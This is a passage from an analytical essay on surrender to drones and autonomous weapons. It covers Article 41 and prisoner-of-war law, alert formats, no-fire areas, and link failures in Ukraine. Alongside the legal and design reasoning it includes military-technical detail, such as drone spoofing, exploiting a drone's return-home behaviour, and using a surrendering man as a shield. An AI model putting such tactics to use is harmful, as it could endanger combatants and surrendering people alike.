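The case-by-case view at least lets a commander weigh factors that differ greatly between weapons. The Oslo experts named the time available for deliberation and the risk to the attacking side. Both favour a person who surrenders to an unmanned aircraft, since it can wait without endangering a crew. The distance to friendly infantry may count against him. For the same conduct, the man at the tree line would have a strong claim to have surrendered if the infantry were 400 metres away, an arguable claim at four kilometres, and one that would probably fail at forty.

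He also can't tell which case he is in, because he can't see where the enemy's infantry are. An autonomous weapon could also get this wrong if its map of its own side's positions is out of date. A rule that depends on distance is therefore harder for software to apply than one that depends only on the man's conduct, and a mistake about a patrol's position could lead the weapon to kill him.

### Article 41 without a feasibility condition

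Jasutis and colleagues reject the American requirement outright. They imagine enemy soldiers 50 metres away who shout that they surrender, leave their trench, put down their weapons and raise their hands while others on their side keep shooting. Article 41 protects those who have clearly expressed the intention to surrender, and they point out that this protection doesn't depend on whether the opposing force can feasibly accept. They also object to the word "offer", which suggests that the soldiers receiving a surrender are free to refuse it.

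On this reading, the surrendering soldiers may still die in the crossfire. Jasutis and colleagues compare them to a wounded man lying between the lines. The enemy may not attack him, but he will get medical care only when someone can reach him safely. This comparison answers the main practical worry about the rule, because a force that recognises a surrender has to stop attacking those people but doesn't have to send anyone into danger at once to fetch them.

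Buchan reaches a similar result by different reasoning. He proposes three tests of an effective surrender, none of which is custody: whether the person has done something that clearly shows he will no longer fight, whether the opposing force could reasonably be expected to discern it, and whether he has submitted unconditionally to his captor's authority. Feasibility matters only to the second test, which depends on what the attackers could perceive in the circumstances. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks fitted with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had wanted to surrender. The Pentagon defended this partly by arguing that a surrender must reach the enemy when he can receive it and act on it. Buchan accepts that reasoning for the confusion of an assault, but adds that a commander with time to spare should use any readily available equipment, such as binoculars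 or night-vision goggles, to check whether the enemy is surrendering.

The text of Article 41 and the matching customary rule, Rule 47, both support Jasutis and colleagues. The US has never ratified Additional Protocol I, which helps explain how its manual can add a condition that the treaty lacks. The argument from the text is stronger for Russia and Ukraine, which are both parties to the protocol. The weakest part of the DCAF study is its scheme of stages. In describing a completed surrender, Jasutis and colleagues write that the enemy may not attack "from this point onwards", which starts the protection later than their answer on Article 41 does, and the earlier moment fits the treaty better.

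### Constructive control

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte go further and argue that a soldier who submits to a remotely operated drone has completed his surrender and is already under the enemy's control. They write about Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project, in which Russian soldiers arrange by hotline to meet a drone and follow it to Ukrainian troops.

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte start from an ordinary case, in which a unit expects a group of Russians to give themselves up and sends one infantry soldier to bring them back. Few people would doubt that the Russians have surrendered once they start following his directions, even though he could not physically restrain them all. He has what they call constructive control, meaning control that the law recognises although he has not laid hands on anyone.

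They argue that a drone operator can do what that soldier does. He can confirm through the camera that the Russian is standing still with his hands raised. He can acknowledge the surrender through a loudspeaker or by moving the drone up and down, much as a captor who doesn't speak the language would use gestures. He can then guide the man to a collection point. The law sets no maximum distance between captor and captive, and it doesn't require a captor to carry a weapon. If twenty Russians can surrender to a barely armed medic, they can surrender to the operator of an unarmed drone, even though he could not stop them from running away.

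The argument works well for the Ukrainian procedure, partly because much is settled before the drone arrives. Wallace and Reeves write that a soldier who has telephoned the hotline but is still with his unit remains a lawful target, because he has only arranged to surrender later. He becomes hors de combat when he meets the drone, puts down his weapon and follows it. They also point out that Iraqi soldiers surrendered to American Apache and Kiowa helicopters in the First Gulf War, so surrendering to an aircraft is not new.

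The two generals, Wallace and Reeves, returned to the subject with Christopher Hart, a US Navy officer, in *Technologically Enabled Surrender Under the Law of Armed Conflict* (*Chicago Journal of International Law*). They trace how the legal consequences of surrender developed and examine its use in Ukraine. They propose an "adaptive interpretation" of the existing rules on surrender that would cover drones and hotlines. This is easier to defend for remotely operated drones, where an enemy soldier is still at the other end of the radio link, than for a weapon that nobody is watching.

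### An autonomous weapon with nobody watching

Suppose a munition is circling a man who has raised his hands, but it has lost its link or nobody has read its alert. Some of Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte's premises still hold in this case, and others depend on how the designers built the weapon.

| Premise | Remotely operated drone | Autonomous weapon, nobody watching |
|---|---|---|
| The law sets no maximum distance between captor and captive | Holds | Holds |
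| A captor need not be armed | Holds | Holds |
| The captor can tell that the person is giving up | The operator judges from the video | Depends on the accuracy of the detector |
| The captor can acknowledge the surrender and give directions | By flight pattern or loudspeaker | Only if the designers provided for it |
| The captor can lead the person to a collection point | The operator can find out where to take him | Only if the weapon has a current and safe route |
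| The captor acts for his side, as a lone soldier would | A member of the force is flying the drone | Doubtful |

The comparison with a lone soldier depends on the last of these. When he tells the Russians to follow him, his army has taken prisoners, even if headquarters doesn't hear until the evening. One of its members knows they exist, can decide what to do if one collapses, and will be held responsible if he shoots them. But nobody on the munition's side knows that the man at the tree line has raised his hands.

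An army that lays mines has trapped a soldier who wanders into the minefield and daren't move, but hardly anyone would call him its prisoner. Someone might object that a state can hold people through its equipment, since a prisoner behind an electronic lock at night is still in the state's power while every guard is asleep. But guards put that prisoner there and expect to find him in the morning.

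A munition in a hold lies somewhere between the lock and the minefield, since it follows the man and responds to what he does. Buchan notes that a person can be in the enemy's power without being physically captured if he is so completely at the enemy's mercy that he no longer poses a military threat. An unarmed man in the open, under an armed aircraft, could fit that description, but he could also step back into the trees, where the weapon might lose him within seconds. The case for constructive control is much stronger once the alert reaches a human who looks at the video and starts giving directions. The weapon is then working as a remotely operated drone, at least for this purpose, and the comparison with the lone soldier applies again.

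On the reading of Article 41 that Jasutis and colleagues defend, the man's raised hands legally protect him from attack even without constructive control, whether or not the weapon can lead him anywhere or its link is working. On the strict feasibility view, he has no such protection. An army holding that view could program its weapons to ignore raised hands and cite its own lack of infantry as the reason. This is a serious objection to applying the strict view to autonomous weapons, because the army chose the shortage that makes the surrender legally ineffective when it sent machines without soldiers behind them.

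### When prisoner-of-war duties begin

The Third Geneva Convention protects people who have "fallen into the power of the enemy". According to Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte, a soldier who only expresses an intention to surrender does not meet that description, but one who effectively surrenders does, even without physical capture. If submitting to a drone is an effective surrender, the operator's side must from that moment give the soldier the care owed to a prisoner of war.

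Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte acknowledge that this raises awkward questions, such as whether Ukraine must airdrop food and shelter to a surrendered soldier who cannot move for a long time, or send medics forward to the wounded. They think these duties are real and that forces should plan for them, but note that a negligent failure would not be a grave breach, the convention's most serious class of violation. On the strict view, surrender takes effect only when the soldier reaches Ukrainian troops, so in theory he remains a lawful target all the way there. They can hardly imagine Ukraine attacking someone who was following its instructions, so the strict view would have little practical effect in their setting, but there is less reassurance with an autonomous weapon that attacks by default.

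Jasutis and colleagues place the start of captivity later, at what they call a completed surrender. For an autonomous weapon with no operator watching, something like their answer makes more sense than starting the duties when the hold begins. A state cannot feed a man if only a circling aircraft has detected him. But if its duties began only at the search, the state could postpone them by leaving alerts unanswered. The duties could reasonably begin when someone able to act on an alert receives it, at least as far as the force can carry them out. No treaty or manual uses those terms, and a court might well choose another moment.

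The timing also affects what the weapon may do if the man runs. If he tries to escape before he has fallen into the enemy's power, he loses his protection and may lawfully be attacked. Afterwards, according to Jasutis and colleagues, his captors may use only the force needed to stop the escape. Article 42 of the Third Geneva Convention allows the use of weapons against escaping prisoners only as an extreme measure and after a suitable warning. A munition without a loudspeaker would have difficulty giving that warning, and it cannot limit itself to a small amount of force.

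Other attackers have to take account of a surrendering soldier as soon as he is hors de combat, long before he becomes a prisoner. Buchan argues that the duty to take feasible precautions in an attack covers people who have surrendered as well as civilians. A mortar crew shelling the soldier's former comrades may therefore have to consider a man standing with his hands up 60 metres from the target, if somebody has told the crew he is there.

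### Making a surrendering enemy wait

New Zealand's military manual addresses the gap between surrender and capture. As Jasutis and colleagues summarise the 2017 edition, enemy soldiers cannot dictate when and where they surrender. Their captors may require them to wait for a lull in the fighting, or for more friendly troops to arrive, before accepting the surrender.

The word "accepting" can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a surrender has no effect until the captors accept it, so soldiers waiting with their hands up remain targets, and the rule would permit a unit to shoot people it had told to stay where they were. On the second, which is the only one compatible with Article 41, the captors may delay taking custody but must not attack anyone who is waiting as instructed.

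British practice in the Falklands War supports this view. A former director of the UK's Army Legal Services said that when some Argentine soldiers had surrendered and others were still shooting, British troops could stay in their positions and tell those who had surrendered to come forward. Soldiers who refused would lose their protection, because they had not submitted to their captors. Buchan, who reports this, adds that the order had to be reasonable and could not send them into crossfire. Captors may therefore decide whether a surrendering soldier stays where he is or comes to them, within the limits his safety requires.

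On the milder reading of New Zealand's rule, an army has not refused a surrender merely because its infantry need an hour to arrive, which favours a handoff. A weapon with a loudspeaker could tell the man at the tree line to stay where he is, but a silent weapon could not. If he walked away from a silent weapon after ten minutes, it would be harsh to treat him as escaping, since nobody had told him to stay. The rule is also written as if the lull or the extra troops will eventually come, and it sets no limit on the wait. An infantry commander who wrote "wait for more troops" into his plan would at least have known that someone was waiting, while the commander of an autonomous weapon might not.

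## Marking the location and getting the alert through

When a soldier is waiting to surrender to an autonomous weapon, its commander finds out only if the weapon gets a message out. The weapon above the soldier holds its fire, but until the alert gets through, any mortar crew, drone team or other autonomous weapon in range may still treat him as a target. The alert therefore has to reach both the infantry who might collect him and anyone who might shoot him first.

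### What the alert should contain

Suppose the munition over the tree line breaks off its attack at 14:20 with ten minutes of battery left, and the nearest infantry are an hour's walk away. A usable alert might look like this.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One number, kept in every update | Stops one man from appearing as three |
| Position and error | Coordinates, give or take 20 metres | Sets the size of the area to protect |
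| Time observed | 14:20:10 | Shows how far he may have moved since |
| Number of people | One | Decides how many soldiers to send |
| Weapons seen | Rifle on the ground, 3 metres from him | Warns the patrol |
| Wounds | None visible | Decides whether a medic goes |
| Behaviour | Hands raised, standing still, no instructions given | Helps a human judge his intention |
| Images | One photograph, to follow | Lets a human check the software |
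| Confidence | 70 per cent, software only | Separates a detection from a confirmed surrender |
| Watch time left | Until 14:30 | Shows when the position will start to go out of date |
| Not observed | The trees behind him, his pockets | Warns of an ambush or a hidden weapon |

A mortar crew needs only the position, its margin of error, the time and an instruction not to fire, so the weapon should send those first. If jamming has slowed the link to 1,000 bits a second, a 500-byte text takes four seconds to send. A small photograph of 30 kilobytes takes four minutes, nearly half the time the munition has left to watch. The photograph is still worth sending when the link allows, because an officer may spot a false alert from it before a patrol sets out.

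The confidence figure should estimate the chance that the man is surrendering. A detector's raw score is a poor substitute, since most alerts can be false where surrender is rare. The operator of a remotely piloted drone can judge that chance himself and add details the alert has no field for, such as that the man keeps pointing at somebody in the ditch behind him.

### Existing message formats

Armed forces already have formats for sending positions between systems. One of the best known is Cursor on Target, an American format that covers what something is, where it is and when the report is valid. The *Cursor-on-Target Message Router User's Guide* (Kristan, Hamalainen and colleagues, 2009) describes a short message with twelve mandatory fields, including an identifier, a type, the coordinates, the horizontal and vertical error, a code for how the sender obtained the position, and an expiry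 time. An optional section can carry velocity and free-text remarks.

The first few rows of the alert fit this format well. Unless the users of the format agreed on an extension, wounds, weapons and behaviour would have to go into the remarks, where a human could read them but fire-control software would probably ignore them.

The alert's type field could get the surrendering soldier killed. It classes a contact as friend, assumed friend, neutral, suspect, hostile, unknown or pending, with a few other values, and none of them means "surrendering". The obvious choice for an enemy soldier is "hostile", but the router that Kristan and colleagues describe can forward messages automatically according to their type. If a rule sends all hostile ground contacts to the artillery, the alert would give the artillery his current, accurate position as a target.

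Marking the soldier as "friend" would keep the artillery away but might encourage a patrol to approach an armed stranger. "Neutral", with a warning in the remarks, is probably the least bad of the existing values, because older software that ignored the remarks would at least not display him as an enemy. A new type for surrendering people would be better. The American symbol standard behind these types has symbols for prisoner collection points, but they mark places where captors gather people they already hold.

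In Ukraine, the natural channel for the alert would be Delta, the digital map on which units share enemy positions and drone video. There appears to be no public information on whether Delta has a marker for surrendering people.

Even the error field can be misread. Kristan and colleagues define the horizontal error as one standard deviation (one sigma). If errors are normally distributed and equal in all directions, a circle of that radius contains the man only 39 per cent of the time, and the radius must be about two and a half times as large to reach 95 per cent. Haivision's *Sensor Point of Interest (SPI) Message*, which documents how one video system fills in the same format, takes the vertical error from a 90 per cent estimate instead. A receiving system that confused the two conventions would draw its circles the wrong size. Haivision's system also reports the centre of the camera's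 picture as the position, so the reported position would be wrong for a man standing at the edge of the frame.

### Warning everyone who might fire

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte raised this problem for remotely operated drones in Articles of War. They asked how a drone unit leading surrendered Russians along a roundabout route would tell other Ukrainian forces that the Russians were hors de combat.

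A surrendering soldier is in the greatest danger just after an attack. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian first-person-view drone team that mostly struck targets a mortar or another drone had already hit. In good conditions, the team needed about 15 minutes from request to impact, and Jajcay writes that a well-trained mortar crew can hit a target in less than five. A drone may therefore already be on its way to a soldier who survives the first strike and raises his hands. Many crews may also be able to see him, since practically every Ukrainian combat unit now has access to live drone video, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

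The warning matters most for other autonomous weapons, because nobody is watching through their cameras. A munition that lost its link before the alert went out won't receive it and will attack the soldier unless its own software detects his raised hands. An alert system therefore can't replace surrender recognition in each weapon.

The infantry also need to know about the weapon that called them. According to Jajcay, Ukrainian infantry often carry small jammers and switch them on when they hear a drone, without checking whose it is. If a patrol did this on its way to the tree line, it could cut off the munition's updates on the man they were going to collect.

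An alert also makes a later attack harder to excuse. Under Article 41's test of what an attacker should have recognised, a mortar crew with the alert on its screen could hardly argue that it had no way to know the soldiers had surrendered.

### Setting up a no-fire area

A no-fire area is a zone, entered in a force's fire-control system, that friendly units may not fire into. American doctrine makes exceptions when the headquarters that set the area approves a particular attack, and when a unit under fire from inside the area shoots back to protect itself. The second exception could easily apply here, since the surrendering soldier's former comrades may still be fighting from the trees behind him.

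Setting up an area for a surrendering person would take roughly these steps:

1. The weapon's alert proposes a centre and a radius.
2. An officer who coordinates fire support checks the proposal against friendly positions and planned attacks, then approves or changes it.
3. The fire-control system sends the area to every crew and autonomous weapon that can reach it, and each confirms receipt.
4. Crews call off any attacks already under way, where they still can.
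5. The area moves as new positions arrive, and an officer cancels it once the man is in custody.

The second step may be too slow. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Fire Support Coordination in the Ground Combat Element* (2001) covers coordination at battalion, regiment and division level, and a request that had to pass through several of those headquarters could take longer than a mortar crew needs to fire. A small provisional area could avoid this delay by taking effect automatically and lapsing after five minutes unless an officer confirms it. A mistake by the software does little harm, since it gives an enemy who never meant to surrender five minutes of safety from some weapons.

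The radius has to cover the error in the position, the distance the man could have walked since the last update, and the scatter of shells and their fragments. Suppose the position error is 50 metres, the scatter is 150 metres, and he walks at four kilometres an hour. With an update every minute, the radius is about 270 metres and the area 22 hectares. With an update every five minutes, the radius grows to about 530 metres and the area to 89 hectares. With one every ten minutes, they grow to nearly 870 metres and 236 hectares.

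Anyone else inside the circle gets the same protection, including soldiers who are still fighting. A commander might accept a no-fire area of 22 hectares for one prisoner but would probably refuse one of 236 in the middle of a battle. A no-fire area is therefore acceptable mainly because of frequent updates, which depend on the link and the munition's battery. An enemy who learned how the system worked could also send out one man with raised hands to shield a machine gun, which is another reason to keep the circle small.

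Every area needs an expiry time, or the map will fill with circles around people who left hours ago. The sample message that Kristan and colleagues print expires after two minutes, which suits a moving aircraft but is much too short for a surrendering soldier when the munition watching him is about to run out of battery. When the munition leaves at 14:30, his position becomes uncertain, but he is still protected. Deleting the circle then would put him back on the list of targets, so the map should keep a warning with the time of the last observation, and crews should have to look for him before firing nearby.

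### Lights and smoke

A drone could also mark the place physically, by shining a light, flashing an infrared strobe or dropping a smoke grenade. These marks need neither a radio link nor satellite navigation, and a patrol 300 metres away may find a man under a light much faster than by following coordinates.

The enemy can also see location markers, and may fire at the surrendering soldier. Infrared light is invisible to the naked eye but shows up in night-vision equipment, which both sides may have. Smoke drifts with the wind and usually lasts only a minute or two. Soldiers also use smoke to mark targets, so a crew that missed the alert might take the smoke as a request to attack.

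It makes sense to save a physical mark until the patrol is close and asks for one, when a brief flash is enough. Even without a light, a munition circling over one spot for ten minutes will reveal the location to anyone watching the sky.

### How links fail

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with other radio signals. An officer interviewed in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) compares it to playing a second rapper over the first, at the same speed, until the listener can't make out the words. Jamming interferes with reception, usually most strongly near the jammer, so a jammer at the front may block commands to the munition while the munition's transmissions still reach an antenna ten kilometres behind the lines. A weapon that has stopped receiving signals should therefore keep sending its alert.

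Hills, buildings and trees also block radio. Jajcay writes that first-person-view drones, whose operators may be up to ten kilometres away, start to lose contact as they near the ground. An autonomous munition that descends for a better look at a man's hands may lose its link for the same reason, and may have to climb again before it can send the alert. A second drone hovering between the weapon and its operators can relay the signal, but if the enemy shoots down the relay, every weapon that depended on it loses contact at once.

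Satellite links avoid most terrain problems but depend on whoever controls the service. In October 2026, new limits disrupted Ukrainian drones that used Starshield, the military-grade version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet. One Ukrainian corps reported connections dropping for 10 to 20 seconds at speeds of only 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). The drones kept flying but were harder to control. A regimental commander quoted in AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces* (2026) said the shutdown lasted one day and his unit lost drones when communications failed.

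Connections soon improved, but a speed limit of 160 kilometres an hour remained. Two soldiers told Cook (2026) that it was still in place in mid-November (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). Accounts differ on who imposed the restrictions. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) attributes them to a White House request, but The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that American officials denied ordering them.

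A gap of 20 seconds would hardly affect an alert, because the weapon could send it again. A munition could slow down to keep its connection, though The Record notes that slower drones were more exposed to Russian attack. The day-long disruption is more worrying because it affected many units at once, and no single weapon could have worked around it.

Interference with satellite navigation is harder to notice, because the alert arrives and looks normal. False signals could shift the munition's calculated position by 800 metres while the alert still gives the error as 20 metres. The no-fire area would then cover an empty field, and the patrol would walk to the wrong wood. Worse, a mortar crew might believe that the man's real position was clear to attack. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* reports that Ukraine has been experimenting since 2023 with navigation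 that matches camera images to the terrain. A weapon with such a system could compare the camera-based position with the satellite one and warn if they differ widely. The photograph also helps, since someone who knows the area may recognise a bend in the road.

An enemy could also forge an alert, perhaps to lure a patrol into an ambush or put a no-fire area over his own guns, so receiving systems must be able to verify the sender. The Ukrainian officer in Laichter and Moroziuk's article describes posing as the operator of Russian drones and sending them false commands. For a time, his unit could make a drone disconnect from its controller and fall out of the sky. Encryption also protects the surrendering soldier. One of Molloy's interviewees explains that anyone with a portable receiver on the right frequency could watch the older analogue drone video, and the soldier's own commanders would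 have reason to do so.

### Failure rates in Ukraine

Jajcay published the most useful figures in June 2025. They cover remotely operated attack drones and come from his own record of his team's flights in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025.

| Outcome | Share of sorties flown |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Brought down by enemy jamming | 31% |
| Brought down by Ukrainian jamming without advance warning | about 3% |
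| Failed through interference from another drone | at least 3% |

Problems with the radio link therefore ended at least about 37 per cent of the flights. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if the count includes missions that headquarters requested but the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference.

The record covers one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting, and Jajcay doesn't give the number of flights. He says commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the losses. His drones used unencrypted analogue radio and needed a continuous link, whereas an autonomous munition can keep flying without one and needs only a few seconds without jamming to send a short text. The 31 per cent is decent evidence of how often small drones met effective jamming in that sector, but it probably overestimates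 how often an alert would fail.

No one appears to have published a comparable count from 2026. Molloy reports that many drone links have since become digital and hop between frequencies, and that drones now use a much wider band than in 2023, which leaves gaps in the jamming. Those changes should help an alert get through, but she also describes both sides as constantly adapting.

### Radio, fibre, mesh and satellite

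| Link | Advantage for an alert | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Light and cheap, and the weapon can circle freely | Jamming, hills and crowded frequencies |
| Fibre-optic cable | Immune to jamming | The cable can snag or break |
| Mesh radio, in which each set passes on messages for others | A message can go around a lost relay | Area-wide jamming can silence many sets together |
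| Satellite | Reaches a distant headquarters despite hills | Equipment, outages and limits set by the provider |

Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable back to their operator. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026 and reports that some later drones reached 40 to 50, so the four kilometres to the tree line would be well within range. But Jajcay writes that such a drone can't really circle a target without risking a tangled cable, and circling is how most aircraft would carry out a hold. Blast or shrapnel can also cut a ground robot's cable, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026).

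A fibre-optic drone can land instead. Both sides already leave such drones beside roads to wait for targets. One that landed within sight of the surrendering man could watch him for much longer than a munition in flight could, over a link that cannot be jammed. It would see less from the ground, and a bush or shell hole could hide him.

The best arrangement for an autonomous weapon is probably two different kinds of communication link, such as a direct radio and a small satellite transmitter for text. The satellite transmitter adds weight and cost, but two radios on neighbouring frequencies would often fail together.

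### Why sending it again may not help

Suppose each attempt to send an alert has a 60 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that three all fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent, so at least one succeeds about 94 per cent of the time.

Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that jamming covers the whole area for as long as the munition stays there. If the average chance per attempt is still 60 per cent, each attempt must succeed about 86 per cent of the time when there is no such jamming, because 0.6 divided by 0.7 is 0.857. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then

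0.7 × (1 − 0.143³) ≈ 0.70.

| Attempts | Independent failures | With a 30% chance of area-wide jamming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 70% |

In the right-hand column, attempts after the second add almost nothing. A single attempt over a different link, with the same 60 per cent chance but unaffected by the jamming, would raise the total from 70 to about 88 per cent. These figures are invented, though the 30 per cent is close to the share of flights that Jajcay's team lost to enemy jammers. A designer who tested a radio on a range without jamming and multiplied the failure rates would get the figures in the left-hand column and be badly overconfident.

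Delivering the alert to one headquarters is also not enough, because each crew may need its own copy. If there are four crews and each has an independent 94 per cent chance of receiving the alert, all four will receive it just over three-quarters of the time. The confirmations in the third step of setting up a no-fire area would show which crews still needed a call by radio or telephone.

### What the weapon does without a link

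The weapon must never resume its attack because it has lost its link or its battery is low. Designers have to choose before launch what it will do instead, and they have four poor options. Once contact is lost, the operator of a remotely operated drone usually can't choose what it does, although many such drones have some preset behaviour. Defense One reports that aerial drones can loiter and reconnect after a brief interruption, while ground robots need constant attention. A remotely operated ground robot that lost its link could simply stop while a soldier was surrendering to it.

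The munition can *stay* with the soldier, tracking his position so that it can report as soon as the jamming ends. But if nobody knows about him, a munition that can't report protects him only from its own attack. Jajcay recalls Ukrainian jammers keeping his team on the ground for hours at a time, so a munition with ten minutes of battery left would probably run out of power before it could report.

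The munition can *fly back to report*. If the jamming ends three kilometres away and the munition cruises at 100 kilometres an hour, the round trip takes about four minutes, including time to send the message. In that time the man could walk about 270 metres or disappear into the trees, and he may think the aircraft has rejected his surrender. Flying back is still usually better than staying, because nobody will set out to collect him until the message arrives. Climbing is worth trying first, because it may restore the link without losing sight of him.

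An enemy could exploit a weapon that always flew back to where it last had a stable signal. Laichter and Moroziuk describe Russian drones that do this. A Ukrainian unit could keep one circling until it ran out of fuel by switching a jammer on and off. A munition that behaved the same way might never get back to the surrendering soldier, so its designers should limit it to one or two such trips.

The munition can *store the alert and send it later*, perhaps on its way out of the area, but the position will then be old. An alert written at 14:20 with a two-minute expiry and sent at 14:35 will have expired before it arrives, and the receiving system may discard it. Changing the time to 14:35 would be worse, because the alert would then show the man at a position he might have left 15 minutes earlier. A stored alert needs its original time, a much longer expiry and a clear label as a last known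 position.

The weapon can also leave. If it is a reusable drone, its operators can retrieve the recording after it lands, but by then the soldier may be dead, captured or back in his trench. If it is a munition that destroys itself without getting a message out, the only record of his surrender is lost. By the time another weapon finds him, he may have given up waiting and picked up his rifle, and that weapon will have no record that he had put it down.

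## How surrendering people reach human custody

When an alert does get through, the man at the tree line and the infantry four kilometres away still have to meet. The infantry can walk to him, a drone can lead him to them, or a ground robot can carry him back or guard him until they arrive. Nearly all the evidence on these routes comes from remotely operated machines in Ukraine, but aircrews faced the same problem much earlier.

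### Surrenders to aircraft in 1941 and 1991

On the morning of 27 August 1941, the German submarine U-570 surfaced south of Iceland directly beneath a British Hudson bomber. It tried to dive again, but the Hudson's depth charges knocked out its electrical power, and the crew believed that chlorine gas was filling the boat. When it resurfaced, the Hudson's crew machine-gunned the men on deck until the Germans held up a white sheet, unaware that the aircraft had no depth charges left.

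The Hudson could not take anyone prisoner, so it circled while its crew called for help by radio. A Catalina flying boat arrived three hours later and took over the watch when the Hudson and a second one that had joined it ran low on fuel. The Catalina's crew had orders to stay until ships came. If none came before sunset, they were to sink the submarine after warning the Germans to get into the water.

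The first ship, an armed trawler, followed flares from the Catalina and arrived at about ten in the evening, some 11 hours after the white sheet appeared. Its captain threatened to open fire if the Germans scuttled the boat, so they were arguably in British hands from then on, but nobody boarded until the next day. Four men from another trawler then crossed on a life raft and took the officers and the wounded off the boat. A Canadian destroyer collected the rest of the crew.

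The wait was dangerous. On the second morning, the crew of a seaplane from a Norwegian squadron, who had not heard about the surrender, bombed the submarine and fired on the trawler but did no damage. Later, a British gunner firing warning shots accidentally hit five of the Germans.

A disabled submarine is much easier to watch than a man near some trees. The Catalina could also circle for 13 hours, while the munition over the tree line has ten minutes of battery left. The sunset order was the British plan for what to do if they could no longer hold the submarine. It at least separated the men from the boat, although it would have left them in the sea off Iceland at nightfall. A munition watching a lone soldier doesn't have that option, because the soldier is the only thing it could destroy.

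The 1991 case involved a remotely operated drone, the Pioneer, which the battleship USS Wisconsin used to direct its guns. According to HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*, forty Iraqi soldiers surrendered to it on 27 February because they thought it had a pilot on board. The U.S. Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)* places the surrender on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait City, shortly after another battleship had shelled the defences. The operators flew the drone low so that the Iraqis would hear the engine and expect more shells. The Iraqis waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets, and the operators called the ship's captain to ask what to do with them.

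It is hard to establish what he did. According to HistoryCentral, helicopters with loudspeakers rounded up surrendering Iraqis on Faylaka on 3 March and flew them to a ship, on their way to prisoner-of-war camps in Saudi Arabia. If the forty were among them, they waited four days, but the chronology does not connect the two events. According to a caption from the photo agency Aflo Images, American ground troops captured the men "later", but it gives no date. American forces probably did take them into custody, but nobody seems to have recorded how long they waited.

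The U.S. Navy adds that people tried to signal all the Pioneer units at some point, possibly to surrender. What happened to them is even less clear. The crew of a reconnaissance drone could report them, but without a plan for prisoners, whether anyone came to collect them depended on what else the force was doing at the time.

### Soldiers go to the person

In the oldest method, soldiers fetch the prisoner. They check the alert, choose a route, warn neighbouring units, and stop in cover within shouting distance. They then call him out into the open, search him, and walk him back.

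This takes longer than it needs to if he can walk. Suppose that everyone covers four kilometres an hour and nothing delays them.

| Arrangement | Soldiers reach him after | He reaches their position after | Soldiers' time in the open |
|---|---|---|---|
| They go all the way to him | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| They meet halfway | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| He walks all the way to them | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | None |

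Sending soldiers to fetch a surrendering man, instead of having him walk to them, doubles the time before he is behind their lines and puts the soldiers in the open for two hours. Fetching him still makes sense if he is wounded, only the soldiers know the way through a minefield, or they have to clear the position anyway.

In the winter of 2026, Ukraine's 131st reconnaissance battalion carried out an operation to clear a position. A platoon commander with the call sign Viter described it in 24 Kanal's *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* (2026). The scouts did not know exactly where in the settlement the Russians were hiding, and used remotely operated ground robots and drones to check buildings and cellars before approaching. One group of scouts met the Russians first, and a Ukrainian soldier died of his wounds. The group pulled back, and bomber drones, first-person-view drones and a robot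 with a heavy machine gun attacked for five to seven minutes. The Russians then shouted that they wanted to surrender, and the Ukrainians captured four or five of them.

The whole operation took almost a day, but Viter counted from the first report that Russians were there. Because the scouts were close enough to talk to the Russians, they probably took them into custody within minutes of the shouting.

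Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot*, a March 2026 report from the Huliaipole sector, may describe the same event. In it, another member of the 131st, call sign Mengel, recalled Russians surrendering after a ground robot fired on them with a machine gun. Soldiers behind the robot covered them with their weapons and led them away. The battalion, the type of operation and the robot's role match. These could still be two operations, because neither man gave a date and Mengel mentioned earlier captures with robots, but there isn't enough evidence to count them separately.

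Mengel also said the Russians did not know a robot was firing at them. They heard a machine gun and gave up. His account is therefore weak evidence that people will knowingly surrender to a machine, though it is good evidence that robots can carry heavy weapons forward for infantry.

### A drone leads the person to soldiers

In late November 2022 Ukraine's military released footage of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon, raised his hands and followed a drone to troops of the 54th Mechanized Brigade. Petro Yatsenko, a spokesman for Ukraine's prisoner-of-war headquarters, said nobody had planned the surrender, the Deccan Herald reported. It worked well enough that the General Staff produced an instructional video within weeks and added drones to the "I Want to Live" hotline, which had opened in September.

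The procedure combines an appointment with a few simple signals. Meduza's *Ukraine General Staff posts Russian how-to video for guided surrender* (2022) and Business Insider both describe the video, and together with the Deccan Herald they give this sequence:

1. The soldier contacts the hotline, and its coordinators give him a place and a time window.
2. He gets there on time, because the drone can fly only briefly.
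3. When he sees the drone, he looks straight at it.
4. He raises his arms to show that he is surrendering and is ready to follow.
5. The drone moves up and down a few metres to acknowledge him.
6. It sets off at walking pace, and he follows it to a meeting point with Ukrainian troops.
7. If its battery runs down on the way, he waits for another drone and then continues.

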